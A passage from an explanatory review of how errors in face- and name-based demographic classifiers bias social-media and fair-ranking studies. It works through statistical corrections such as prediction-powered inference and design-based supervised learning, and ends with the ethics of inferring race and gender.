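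The chess rankings were much less fair with the tools' labels than with correct ones. With labels from one combination of name-based tools, the ranking was less fair than the original, which had not been adjusted for fairness. That combination had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic, and three Hispanic men as White. The algorithm therefore counted highly ranked White players towards the Hispanic quota, and actual Hispanic men ended up with a smaller share of the top places than before. The tools also labelled some high-scoring men as women, so the algorithm did less to move women up.

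The equestrian rankings came closer to the fair result on average, but Asian men remained under-represented because most of the tools confused them with White men. An average measure of fairness did not show this under-representation. Ghosh and colleagues advise against using inferred labels in fair ranking unless they are extremely accurate.

Some of these failures came from mislabelling very few people. In the list of founders, the tools labelled only five people as Hispanic men, and all five were White or Asian. Results for such small groups would probably vary with another list, but they still show that a procedure designed to help a group can harm it when the labels are wrong.

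### When comparing two samples with one tool is safe

Many Twitter studies have a good defence because they compare groups and do not need exact counts. For example, Chakraborty and colleagues compared the users who promoted a trending topic with all users, using Face++ labels for both. If the software undercounts women at the same rate in both samples, the comparison can still show correctly which has the larger share of women.

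The share formula shows when this works. If recall (r) and the fraction of outsiders who wrongly receive the group's label (f) are the same in both samples, then:

measured difference in shares = (r − f) × true difference in shares

The measured difference is smaller than the true one but in the same direction, as long as the software gives the label to members more often than to non-members. A finding that a group is under-represented would then understate the shortfall.

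The difficult part is keeping r and f the same. This requires:

- the same version of the software and pictures of similar quality;
- similar people within the group, since recall is an average over, for example, darker-skinned and lighter-skinned women;
- similar people outside the group, since some outsiders are much more likely than others to receive the wrong label;
- similar losses from both samples when the researchers discard accounts without a usable face.

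The study of trending topics meets the first condition reasonably well, because the promoters came from the same collection of labelled users. It meets the second and third less well, because different topics attract different people. In the earlier example with Face++'s 2017 error rates, women were half of all users, but their measured share was 44% overall and 33% among darker-skinned users. If only darker-skinned users promoted a topic, and half of them were women, women would therefore seem scarcer among the promoters than among all users.

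Chakraborty and colleagues counted a group as under-represented if its share of a topic's promoters was below 80% of its share of all users. In this example, the women's measured share would be 76% of the baseline, which is below that threshold. Their own data do not show such an effect for #GrowingUpInABlackChurch, where it might be expected. Face++ labelled 53% of that hashtag's promoters as Black and 63% as women. Its errors for Black women may have been less severe on Twitter than on the parliament portraits, or more than 63% of the promoters may have been women.

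### Middle-aged Black women and trending topics

The claim that middle-aged Black women were the most under-represented group is harder to defend because it depends on three labels together, those for age, race and gender. If the errors found in the check on 100 pictures were independent, all three labels would be correct for 47% of users, and possibly for a smaller share of Black women.

Uniform errors would hide under-representation rather than create it. Black women were 7.13% of the labelled users and middle-aged people 9.3%, so middle-aged Black women were about 0.66% if every group had the same age distribution. If this was also their true share and Face++ recognised 47% of them, their measured share would fall by only 23% in a topic that attracted half as many of them as expected.

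The errors may differ between topics, though. Over half of the people labeled as middle-aged Black women would be someone else, and many could be younger Black women whose age Face++ had overestimated. If younger Black women accounted for half of the false labels, a topic that attracted the usual share of middle-aged Black women but no younger Black women would show a 26% drop in the measured share of middle-aged Black women, enough to count as under-representation under the 80% rule.

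Chance is an even bigger problem. The study included topics with as few as 100 labelled promoters. A group of 100 users drawn at random would include an average of 0.66 people labelled as middle-aged Black women, and there is a 51% chance that it would include none. Having none would count as under-representation, though just one would put middle-aged Black women above their expected share. So about half of topics this small would under-represent them even if the promoters were a random selection of users. For White women, who made up 35.1% of the sample, the figure would be about 8%.

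The study ranked groups by the share of topics in which they fell below the 80% line, a method that makes small groups look more under-represented than large ones. This bias would affect middle-aged Black men about as much, so it does not explain why women came out worse. But because of it, the ranking cannot show how much of the shortfall was real. Combining the promoters of all 1,430 topics would have nearly removed the effect of chance. Even 100 promoters per topic would give about 950 expected cases, counting people once for each topic they promoted.

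The broader finding about women is better supported. Women made up more of the sample than men, so they were less likely to fall below the 80% line by chance, yet they fell below it more often. Differences between topics in skin tone, age or hairstyle could still have contributed to this result.

### Who has the most followers

Messias and colleagues compared groups on an outcome, so the shrinkage formula applies to their study directly. They reported how far each group's share of the 1% most-followed accounts differed from its share of the whole sample. The differences were +31% for White men, −7% for White women, +12% for Black men and −56% for Black women. (The paper's discussion gives smaller figures for several groups, but these match its results for Twitter lists, not followers.)

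These figures imply 1.31% of the users labelled as White men were in the top 1%, compared with 0.44% of those labelled as Black women. The next table shows what the true figures would be under two sets of gender error rates for Face++, assuming the race labels were correct and the gender errors were unrelated to follower counts.

| Group | As measured | With 2019 error rates, everyday photographs | With 2017 error rates, parliament portraits |
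|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1.31% | 1.37% | 1.36% |
| White women | 0.93% | 0.92% | 0.92% |
| Black men | 1.12% | 1.28% | 1.63% |
| Black women | 0.44% | 0.40% | 0.44% |

The low figure for Black women hardly changes, because few men are labelled "woman". The gap between Black men and Black women grows, because removing mislabelled women from the male group raises the men's figure. The advantage of White men over Black men shrinks with the 2019 rates and reverses with the 2017 rates.

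The reversal is probably unrealistic. The 2017 error rates could have produced the sample in Messias and colleagues only if 69% of the Black users were women. The 2019 rates require 53%, which is more plausible. The 2017 column also treats Black users as darker-skinned and White users as lighter-skinned, which is only roughly true. Even so, the ranking of White and Black men depends on error rates that nobody measured for this sample.

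If errors were related to follower counts, they could in principle have produced any of these gaps. To explain the whole shortfall of Black women, Face++ would have to recognise them less than half as often among the most-followed accounts as among everyone else. That seems unlikely, especially if popular accounts have better portraits. A smaller difference in recognition could explain the overall gender gap, with women making up 53% of the sample but 43% of the top 1%. If Face++ had the accuracy that An and Weber found in their check against profile texts, its recall for women would have to fall from 82% to 64% among popular accounts to create that gap where none existed. This is a large fall, but the software's recall has differed by more than that between groups of women.

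The evidence on who follows whom is weaker for Asian users. Messias and colleagues found that Black users followed other Black users far more than expected, but that users labelled Asian followed other users labelled Asian 10% less than expected. The labels may have been too inaccurate to reveal a preference. Suppose that 6% of users were Asian, but that Face++'s errors led it to label 18.3% as Asian. Suppose also that 20% of the accounts Asian users followed were Asian, compared with 5% for everyone else. Because Face++ labelled both the followers and the accounts they followed, the study would measure about 21% for users labelled Asian and 18% for everyone else, so the fourfold difference would almost disappear.

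The choice of baseline also affects the result. Of the accounts followed by users labelled Asian, 16% were also labelled Asian. The researchers compared this with the 18% of the whole sample labelled Asian, but only 13% of all the followed accounts they labelled were given that label. Compared with 13%, users labelled Asian followed other accounts labelled Asian slightly more than expected.

Random errors would have made Black users' preference for following one another look weaker than it was. Related errors could have made it look stronger. For example, if Face++ labelled many South Asian users Black, and those users followed one another, their connections would count as Black users following Black users.

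The calculations here show only that label errors could have changed some of the findings in the two Twitter studies. To establish that either study reached a wrong conclusion, researchers would need to repeat its analysis with better labels for the same users. TeBlunthuis and colleagues leave such replications of published work to future research.

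## Correcting estimates with validation data

A researcher who knows how often a classifier errs can calculate a group's true share from its measured share. The calculation is simple, but the error rates have to apply to the people in the study, and rates from published audits often don't. Most correction methods therefore start from a validation sample, the part of a study's own data that has both reference labels and the classifier's labels.

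### Solving for the true share

The share formula gives the measured share q from the true share p, the recall r, and the fraction f of outsiders who wrongly receive the group's label. Solving it for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (r − f)

In the earlier example, women were half of the users in each skin-tone group, but Face++'s 2017 error rates put their measured share at 33.1% among darker-skinned users and 45.5% among lighter-skinned users. The table shows these shares corrected with each group's own error rates, and then with the pooled rates for all the women and men in the audit (a recall of 78.7% and a false-label rate of 0.7%).

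| | Darker-skinned users | Lighter-skinned users | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share of women | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Measured share | 33.1% | 45.5% | 12 points |
| Corrected with each group's own rates | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Corrected with pooled rates | 41.5% | 57.4% | 16 points |

The pooled correction makes the false gap larger. It subtracts the same number from both shares and divides both by 0.78, which increases any difference between them by 28%. That would be right if the software had the same error rates in both groups, because equal error rates shrink a real difference. Here the difference exists only because the error rates are unequal, so a correction needs separate rates for each subgroup.

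Pooled rates can also bias the estimate for a whole sample. If 13.7% of the users have darker skin, the measured share of women among all users is 44%, and the pooled correction raises it to 55%. Nearly half of the women in the audit had darker skin, so the pooled recall for women is too low for this sample, and the correction overestimates their share.

### When error rates carry over from one dataset to another

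Separate error rates for each subgroup are not enough if they were measured on photographs unlike the ones being studied. If the researcher corrects the same two shares with Face++'s error rates for Black and White people in the 2019 test on everyday pictures, the estimates become 37% women among darker-skinned users and 49% among lighter-skinned users, which leaves the false gap at 12 points. The researcher cannot tell from the classifier's labels alone which audit is closer to the truth.

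Berry, Sirianni and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating group properties in online social networks with a classifier*, state that for error rates measured on a test set to apply to a study, the people in both must have the same mix of features within each true group. The groups may differ in size, so a test set can contain twice as many women as the study, but its women must resemble the study's women in everything that affects the label, such as skin tone, hair, age and picture quality. Official portraits of parliamentarians are unlikely to meet this condition for a study of Twitter profile pictures.

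Berry and colleagues therefore draw the sample before anyone labels it. Their procedure starts at one account and moves repeatedly to a randomly chosen connection. Such a walk reaches well-connected accounts more often, so each account gets a weight of one divided by its number of connections. People then label some of the sampled accounts, a classifier trained on those labels handles the rest, and a correction adjusts the totals. With several groups, the formula above becomes a matrix equation:

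p = C⁻¹m

Here m is the vector of measured shares, and each column of C gives the proportion of one true group that the classifier assigns to each label.

They tested the procedure on simulated networks of 10,000 people with a 20% minority. When the classifier mislabelled 20% of each group, the minority's measured share rose to about 30%. Increasing the sample from 1,000 to 3,000 people hardly reduced this error, but it made the corrected estimates, which were right on average, more precise.

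Errors caused even more bias in estimates of whether people connect mainly with their own group. On an index from −1 to 1, where 0 means random mixing, the true value averaged 0.42 and the uncorrected estimates were about 0.35 too low, so a close-knit minority would have seemed to mix almost at random. The correction removed nearly all of this bias, though individual estimates still had a standard deviation of 0.14.

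A similar correction might help with the finding that Black Twitter users follow one another more than expected, but it would have to assume that the classifier's errors on two connected users are independent, because the matrix for connections multiplies their error rates. That assumption could fail if friends have similar hairstyles or skin tones.

Correction also makes estimates less certain. It multiplies the variance of an estimated share by 1/(r − f)², which is 1.6 when the classifier recognises 90% of each of two groups and 2.8 when it recognises 80%. Berry and colleagues found that the variance rose quickly once recall fell below 80%. For connections within the minority, uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth than corrected ones when the classifier mislabelled 30% of each group.

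Using these factors assumes that the error rates are known exactly, which they never are. The 2017 audit included about 270 darker-skinned women, so Face++'s recall for them could plausibly have been between 60% and 71%. The corrected share of women among darker-skinned users could then be between 46% and 55%, and this range doesn't account for any difference between the parliamentarians in the audit and Twitter users.

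### Maximum likelihood adjustment

A study that compares women's and men's popularity has to correct the averages of the two groups as well as their sizes. TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose a method for this called maximum likelihood adjustment. Suppose every user has a face label and a few hundred also have a reference label. The method fits three models together:

- The main model gives the probability that a woman or a man is popular, which is the result the researcher wants.
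- The error model gives the probability of each face label, depending on the person's true gender, popularity and other known traits.
- The exposure model gives the probability that a user is a woman before anyone looks at the face label.

For a user with a reference label, the method multiplies the three probabilities for the known gender. For everyone else, it does the multiplication once as if the user were a woman and once as if the user were a man, and adds the results:

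P(outcome, label) = Σ P(outcome | gender) × P(label | gender, outcome) × P(gender)

A computer then searches for the values that make the whole dataset most probable. In effect, the method counts a user whose gender is uncertain partly as a woman and partly as a man. At Face++'s 2017 error rates, a darker-skinned user labelled "man" has a 26% chance of being a woman if half of the group are women. If 60% of men and 50% of women are popular, as in the earlier example, that chance is 22% for a popular user and 30% for an unpopular one.

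TeBlunthuis and colleagues compared the method with three others. Multiple imputation fills in the missing true labels many times, analyses each completed dataset and pools the results. GMM calibration predicts the true label from the classifier's label and other variables, then combines the result with an analysis of the hand-labelled cases. Pseudo-likelihood takes its error rates from a published confusion matrix and needs no validation sample. The simulated datasets had 1,000 to 10,000 cases, of which 100 to 400 had reference labels, and the classifiers were only 72% to 74% accurate. The table shows which methods gave estimates centred on the true value.

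| What the classifier measured | Maximum likelihood adjustment | Multiple imputation | GMM calibration | Pseudo-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory variable, unrelated errors | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Explanatory variable, errors related to the outcome | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome, unrelated errors | Yes | No | Not tested | No |
| Outcome, errors related to an explanatory variable | Yes | No | Not tested | No |

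The third result for multiple imputation is taken from the simulation, although a summary table in the same paper lists the method as working in that situation. Analysing only the hand-labelled cases also gave estimates that were correct on average in all four situations, but they were less precise. In the fourth and hardest situation, maximum likelihood adjustment did much better than hand labels alone only when the dataset was large.

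The method depends on a correct error model. For face labels, the model must allow the error rate for women to differ by skin tone or race, and allow errors to depend on the outcome. Using a single rate for all women would repeat the mistake of the pooled correction. The validation sample should be drawn at random from the study's own users, or at random within groups that the models account for, and it must be large enough to estimate all these rates. With few reference labels, the confidence intervals became inaccurate when the classifier measured the outcome.

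Researchers can also use a validation sample to check which methods are safe, by testing whether popularity helps to predict the face label among people of the same true gender. If it does, the errors are related to the outcome, and GMM calibration and pseudo-likelihood are unsuitable. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend publishing the uncorrected results alongside the corrected ones.

### Prediction-powered inference

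Another approach measures the combined effect of the errors and needs no model of how they arise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, begin with the average of the classifier's labels in the full dataset. They then subtract the average error in the validation sample, which they call the rectifier:

corrected share = average label in the full data − average of (label − truth) in the validation sample

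Counting "woman" as 1 and "man" as 0, the average label among the darker-skinned users is 33.1%. A validation sample would show labels averaging about 16.9 points below the truth, and subtracting −16.9 from 33.1 gives 50%. The researcher doesn't need to know why the software missed the women. The 95% confidence interval is:

corrected share ± 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / n + variance of the labels / N)

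Here n is the number of people in the validation sample and N is the number in the full dataset. With a million users, the second term is close to zero, so the precision of the result depends on the number of reference labels and on how much the errors vary.

The method makes no assumption about the classifier's accuracy, but its basic version requires the validation sample to come from the same population as the rest of the data. The classifier must also be independent of the validation sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that intervals become too narrow if the same data both train a model and correct it. A commercial face service is normally independent of the researcher's validation sample. A general AI model may not be if the researcher kept changing the prompt until the answers matched the validation labels. Using separate samples to choose the prompt and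 to correct the results would avoid this problem.

Poor software labels can make the prediction-powered estimate less precise than one that ignores the software, though they don't bias it. Suppose that 6% of Twitter users are Asian, and that Face++ recognises 90% of them and labels 13.7% of everyone else Asian, as in one of the earlier scenarios. With 400 reference labels, simply counting the Asian people among them gives a margin of error of 2.3 points, while the prediction-powered estimate has a margin of 3.4 points. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by choosing how much weight to give the predictions. Here it would give Face++'s labels a weight of about 0.29 and reach a margin of 2.1 points, barely better than the simple count. Any of the three estimates could distinguish a true Asian share of 6% from the 18.3% that Face++ would report.

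### Design-based supervised learning

A simple random sample contains few people from small groups. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, lets researchers check some people more often than others, as long as they know each person's chance of selection. It works in four steps:

1. The researcher draws a validation sample with known probabilities and obtains reference labels.
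2. A statistical model learns from these labels to predict the true label from the classifier's output and other information. The researcher splits the data into parts, often five, and predicts each part with a model trained on the others.
3. Each person receives a corrected value, the prediction plus an adjustment if the person was in the validation sample.
4. The corrected values replace the true outcome in an ordinary analysis, such as a regression.

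The corrected value is:

Ỹ = g + (R/π)(Y − g)

Here g is the prediction, Y is the reference label, π is the person's probability of selection, and R is 1 for people in the validation sample and 0 for everyone else. Suppose the model gives each of 1,000 users a 90% chance of being a woman, and the researcher checks 100 of them and finds 80 women. The predictions add up to 900. Each checked person represents ten users, so finding ten fewer women than predicted lowers the total by 100, to 800. An individual's corrected value can be absurd (a checked man gets −8.1), but the averages are right even if the model is bad.

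*Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) describes this method and prediction-powered inference as closely related. The two corrections for a share are almost identical if everyone has the same chance of selection and the classifier's label is the prediction.

In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, an uncorrected analysis of labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction method on 18 text datasets. In a dataset about misinformation, a language model was 78% accurate and its estimated shares were off by nine points. With 100 hand labels, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the hand labels alone. Reaching the same precision by hand labeling alone would have taken about 135 labels, so the language model's 500 labels replaced roughly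 35 hand labels.

The problem arises with images as well as text. Rister Portinari Maranca, Chung and colleagues apply the method to images in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* and find that even the few errors made by highly accurate systems can cause substantial bias.

The method fails if some people have no chance of selection, if the researcher doesn't know the selection probabilities, or if the reference labels are wrong. The 2023 version also covers only outcomes, whereas social-media studies mostly use gender and race as explanatory variables. Simple comparisons can still be corrected, because a group's average is the ratio of two shares. Among the darker-skinned users in the popularity example, 38.4% are popular and labelled "man", and 66.9% are labelled "man", so the distorted estimate is that 57.4% of men are popular. Correcting each share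 separately gives 30% and 50%, and their ratio is the true figure of 60%.

### Tests that allow for classifier error

Some researchers adjust a statistical test instead of the estimate, as Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes did in *Fairness is in the details*, their audit of face datasets. They examined 10,000 computer-generated faces and a sample of 1,500 celebrity photographs. If the software is 94% accurate on gender, their procedure replaces a random 6% of its labels with draws from the expected distribution, which in this audit was half women and half men. It repeats this several times and takes the median result.

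The adjustment makes the tests more lenient. In 135 tests of overall shares, the collection passed 20 times with the adjustment and six times without it. When the researchers compared men and women by age and skin type, the adjustment changed 88 of 126 results, 84 of them towards finding no difference. The researchers acknowledge that the method finds no difference too readily in these comparisons, but they prefer this to discouraging users with false alarms. The method needs only 100 to 1,000 hand-labelled pictures.

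Random replacement doesn't undo systematic misclassification, however. Face++'s labels for the darker-skinned users in the earlier example are 82.4% accurate, and the measured share of women is 33.1%. Replacing 17.6% of the labels at random would raise that share to only 36%, and a test on a large sample would still wrongly indicate that women were under-represented. Using the same hand-labelled pictures to correct the estimate would be more useful, because it would give the likely size of the imbalance.

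### How many reference labels a study needs

Researchers can also use the prediction-powered interval to plan how many reference labels to collect. The table gives the approximate number needed to estimate the share of women within a chosen margin of error, assuming a very large dataset, a true share of 50% and Face++'s 2017 error rates.

| Margin of error | Darker-skinned users | Lighter-skinned users | Either group, hand labels only |
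|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 230 | 80 | 380 |
| 3 points | 630 | 220 | 1,070 |
| 2 points | 1,420 | 490 | 2,400 |

The group with more errors needs nearly three times as many labels for the same precision. If that group is small, a simple random sample gives it fewer labels than the other group.

Measuring recall for a small subgroup takes even more work. If the software recognises 80% of Black women, a researcher needs pictures of about 250 Black women to estimate that figure to within five percentage points. Finding them would require checking about 3,450 random pictures, given the demographic shares in the trending-topics study.

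Oversampling makes this more manageable. Suppose Face++ labels 7,130 of 100,000 users as Black women. The researcher checks 300 of them and 700 of the other 92,870 users. If 240 of the 300 are Black women, the labeled group contains about 5,700 Black women. If 14 of the 700 are also Black women, the software has missed about 1,860, and its recall is 75%. The researcher has to weight the two samples by their selection probabilities, because each user checked in the larger group represents 133 users and each one checked in the smaller group represents only 24.

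The main weakness is that the sample contained only 14 missed women, a count consistent with recall anywhere from 67% to 86%. A better design would divide the other users into smaller groups and check more of those whom Face++ labelled as Black men or White women, since missed Black women are more likely to be among them, while still giving everyone else some chance of selection.

### What to keep and what to report

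Researchers should store the classifier's full output, because probabilities carry more information than labels. Egami and colleagues' method can use the probabilities directly, along with labels from any number of other tools. For example, it could combine a face label, a name-based probability and a general AI model's answer in one prediction. Berry and colleagues cite a comparison in which a correction based on calibrated probabilities did slightly better on average than one based on the confusion matrix.

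The date and version of the tool matter because an update can change its error rates, as Face++'s 2018 update did. A validation sample labelled by one version cannot correct labels from another. If the tool is updated during data collection, the study needs separate validation samples for the periods before and after the update. Publishing the annotation instructions would help others check the reference labels. According to *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*, none of the 67 studies did so, and only five linked to their code or data.

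Recall and precision for each group let readers make a rough correction themselves. Mueller, Wood-Doughty and colleagues (2020), in *Demographic Representation and Collective Storytelling*, report both in a study of about 257,000 Twitter users who posted about #MeToo and related topics. Their tools inferred race from tweets and followed accounts, not faces, and they tested the labels against users' self-reports. A group's number of correct labels is its measured share times its precision, and dividing by recall adds the members the tools missed:

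| | Precision | Recall | Measured share | Rough corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 93.3% | 87.3% | 60% | 64% |
| Black | 50.8% | 81.3% | 25% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 52.2% | 19.4% | 5% | 14% |
| Asian | 20.0% | 32.4% | 10% | 6% |

The last column is calculated from the published figures and depends on the test users resembling the #MeToo users, including in their racial mix. It suggests that there were nearly as many Hispanic users as Black users, whereas the labels showed about a fifth as many.

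To favour precision, Mueller and colleagues labelled a user's race only if two classifiers agreed, which left about a third of users without a race label. They wrote that they were reasonably sure of the labels they assigned to people of colour, but in their own test, four in five users labelled Asian were not Asian. Any finding about what Asian users posted is therefore mostly based on posts by people who are not Asian. Readers can see this only because the paper gives the figures by group.

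### Where reference labels can come from

The most reliable reference labels come from the people themselves, as when the British Social Attitudes Survey collected respondents' Twitter names. But people who agree to share an account may differ from those who refuse, and the researcher doesn't know how likely anyone was to agree. Writing to a random sample of users has the same problem when few reply, as happened in the survey of scholars that tested name-based tools. Unsolicited messages might also count as spam under Twitter's rules, according to *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users*.

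Profile descriptions cost less but cover few people. The review cites a search of 14 million users in which fewer than 0.1% matched precise patterns for stating their race. Users who state their race are not a random sample, and they may also post more distinctive pictures or text, so a tool that works well for them may work less well for others.

Annotators can label any picture, so the researcher can freely choose which pictures to sample. But annotators can judge only perceived gender or race, and they sometimes agree poorly with each other. In one study in the review, crowd workers' agreement on users' traits was only 0.45, where 1 means complete agreement. A correction based on such labels moves the estimate towards the annotators' judgments, so it doesn't remove any mistakes they share with the software.

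*Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) presents a method for combining cheap and expensive reference labels. Annotators label a random sample, and a more accurate source labels a random subset of it. The method uses the more accurate labels to adjust the annotators' labels, then uses the adjusted labels to correct the software's. In experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the more accurate labels alone, provided that the annotators' labels contained useful information.

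For gender, annotators could judge the pictures, and some of the account holders could then report their own gender. Chew and Williams require that cases on which all annotators agree also have some chance of selection, so researchers could not ask only when annotators disagree. The unanimous cases matter here because annotators may all misjudge a transgender woman or a woman with short hair. People who decline to answer remain a problem because the method requires known selection probabilities at both stages.

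### What correction cannot repair

A validation sample of users with one detected face gives no information about the users whom the face rule removed. The trending-topics study kept about 42% of the four million US users with a valid picture address. If, after a perfect correction, women made up half of the users it kept, their share of all four million could still be anywhere from 21% to 79%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but labeling more of the kept users would not narrow the range.

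The validation sample therefore has to include accounts whose profile pictures show dogs or groups, and accounts with no picture. Annotators can't label these accounts from a picture, so the reference labels must come from surveys or other parts of the profile. Design-based supervised learning can then use whatever information is available for each account. The software adds little for accounts without a face, so the precision of estimates for them depends almost entirely on the number of reference labels.

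The matrix C has no inverse when the software lacks a category for a group in the population. For example, if the population includes women, men and non-binary people but the software returns only "male" and "female", C has three columns and two rows. The same problem arises for Hispanic users when the labels are White, Black and Asian. A researcher can still estimate these groups' shares from the reference labels if the people supplying them could choose the right category. With 1,000 random reference labels and a non-binary share of 1%, the estimate would rest on about ten people and have a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. If the people supplying the labels also had to choose between "woman" and "man", no correction could recover the non-binary share.

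### Whether researchers should infer race and gender at all

Some objections to demographic classification would remain even if every estimate were accurate. Software that assigns race or gender from appearance treats both as visible facts and overrides how people describe themselves. The people classified have usually not agreed to it. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which social-media users worried that software inferring their traits threatened their autonomy. Stored race labels can also be stolen, published or used in ways the original researchers did not intend.

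The main reply is that researchers could not otherwise measure inequality. Mueller and colleagues wanted to know whether an online movement with roots in the work of Black women gave women of colour an equal voice, but Twitter provided no data on users' race. *Methods to Establish Race or Ethnicity of Twitter Users* similarly argues that health researchers cannot address disparities between groups without evidence of what causes them. That review also recommends involving members of the communities under study. Mueller and colleagues altered the tweets they quoted so that readers could not trace the writers. They also acknowledge that none of them is a woman of colour, and present their results as grounds for further study rather than final conclusions.

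The reply justifies estimating group differences, which is different from labelling every user. It also depends on accurate measurements. If a study reports the views of "Asian users" and four in five of them are not Asian, it has intruded on people's privacy without measuring the inequality it was meant to find.

Validation data further weaken the case for mass labelling. In the example of the Asian share, reference labels for 400 people gave a margin of 2.3 points on their own, and adding Face++ labels for everyone else reduced it to 2.1 at best. If those 400 people had volunteered the information, the study could have answered its question without inferring anyone's race. Mass labelling is easier to justify when groups are small, effects are subtle and the software is accurate enough that far fewer reference labels are needed. TeBlunthuis and colleagues recommend analysing hand-labelled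 data first and using a classifier only if the result is too imprecise. They cite statistical reasons and the resources needed to build and check a classifier, but this order would also spare many users from being labelled without their consent.
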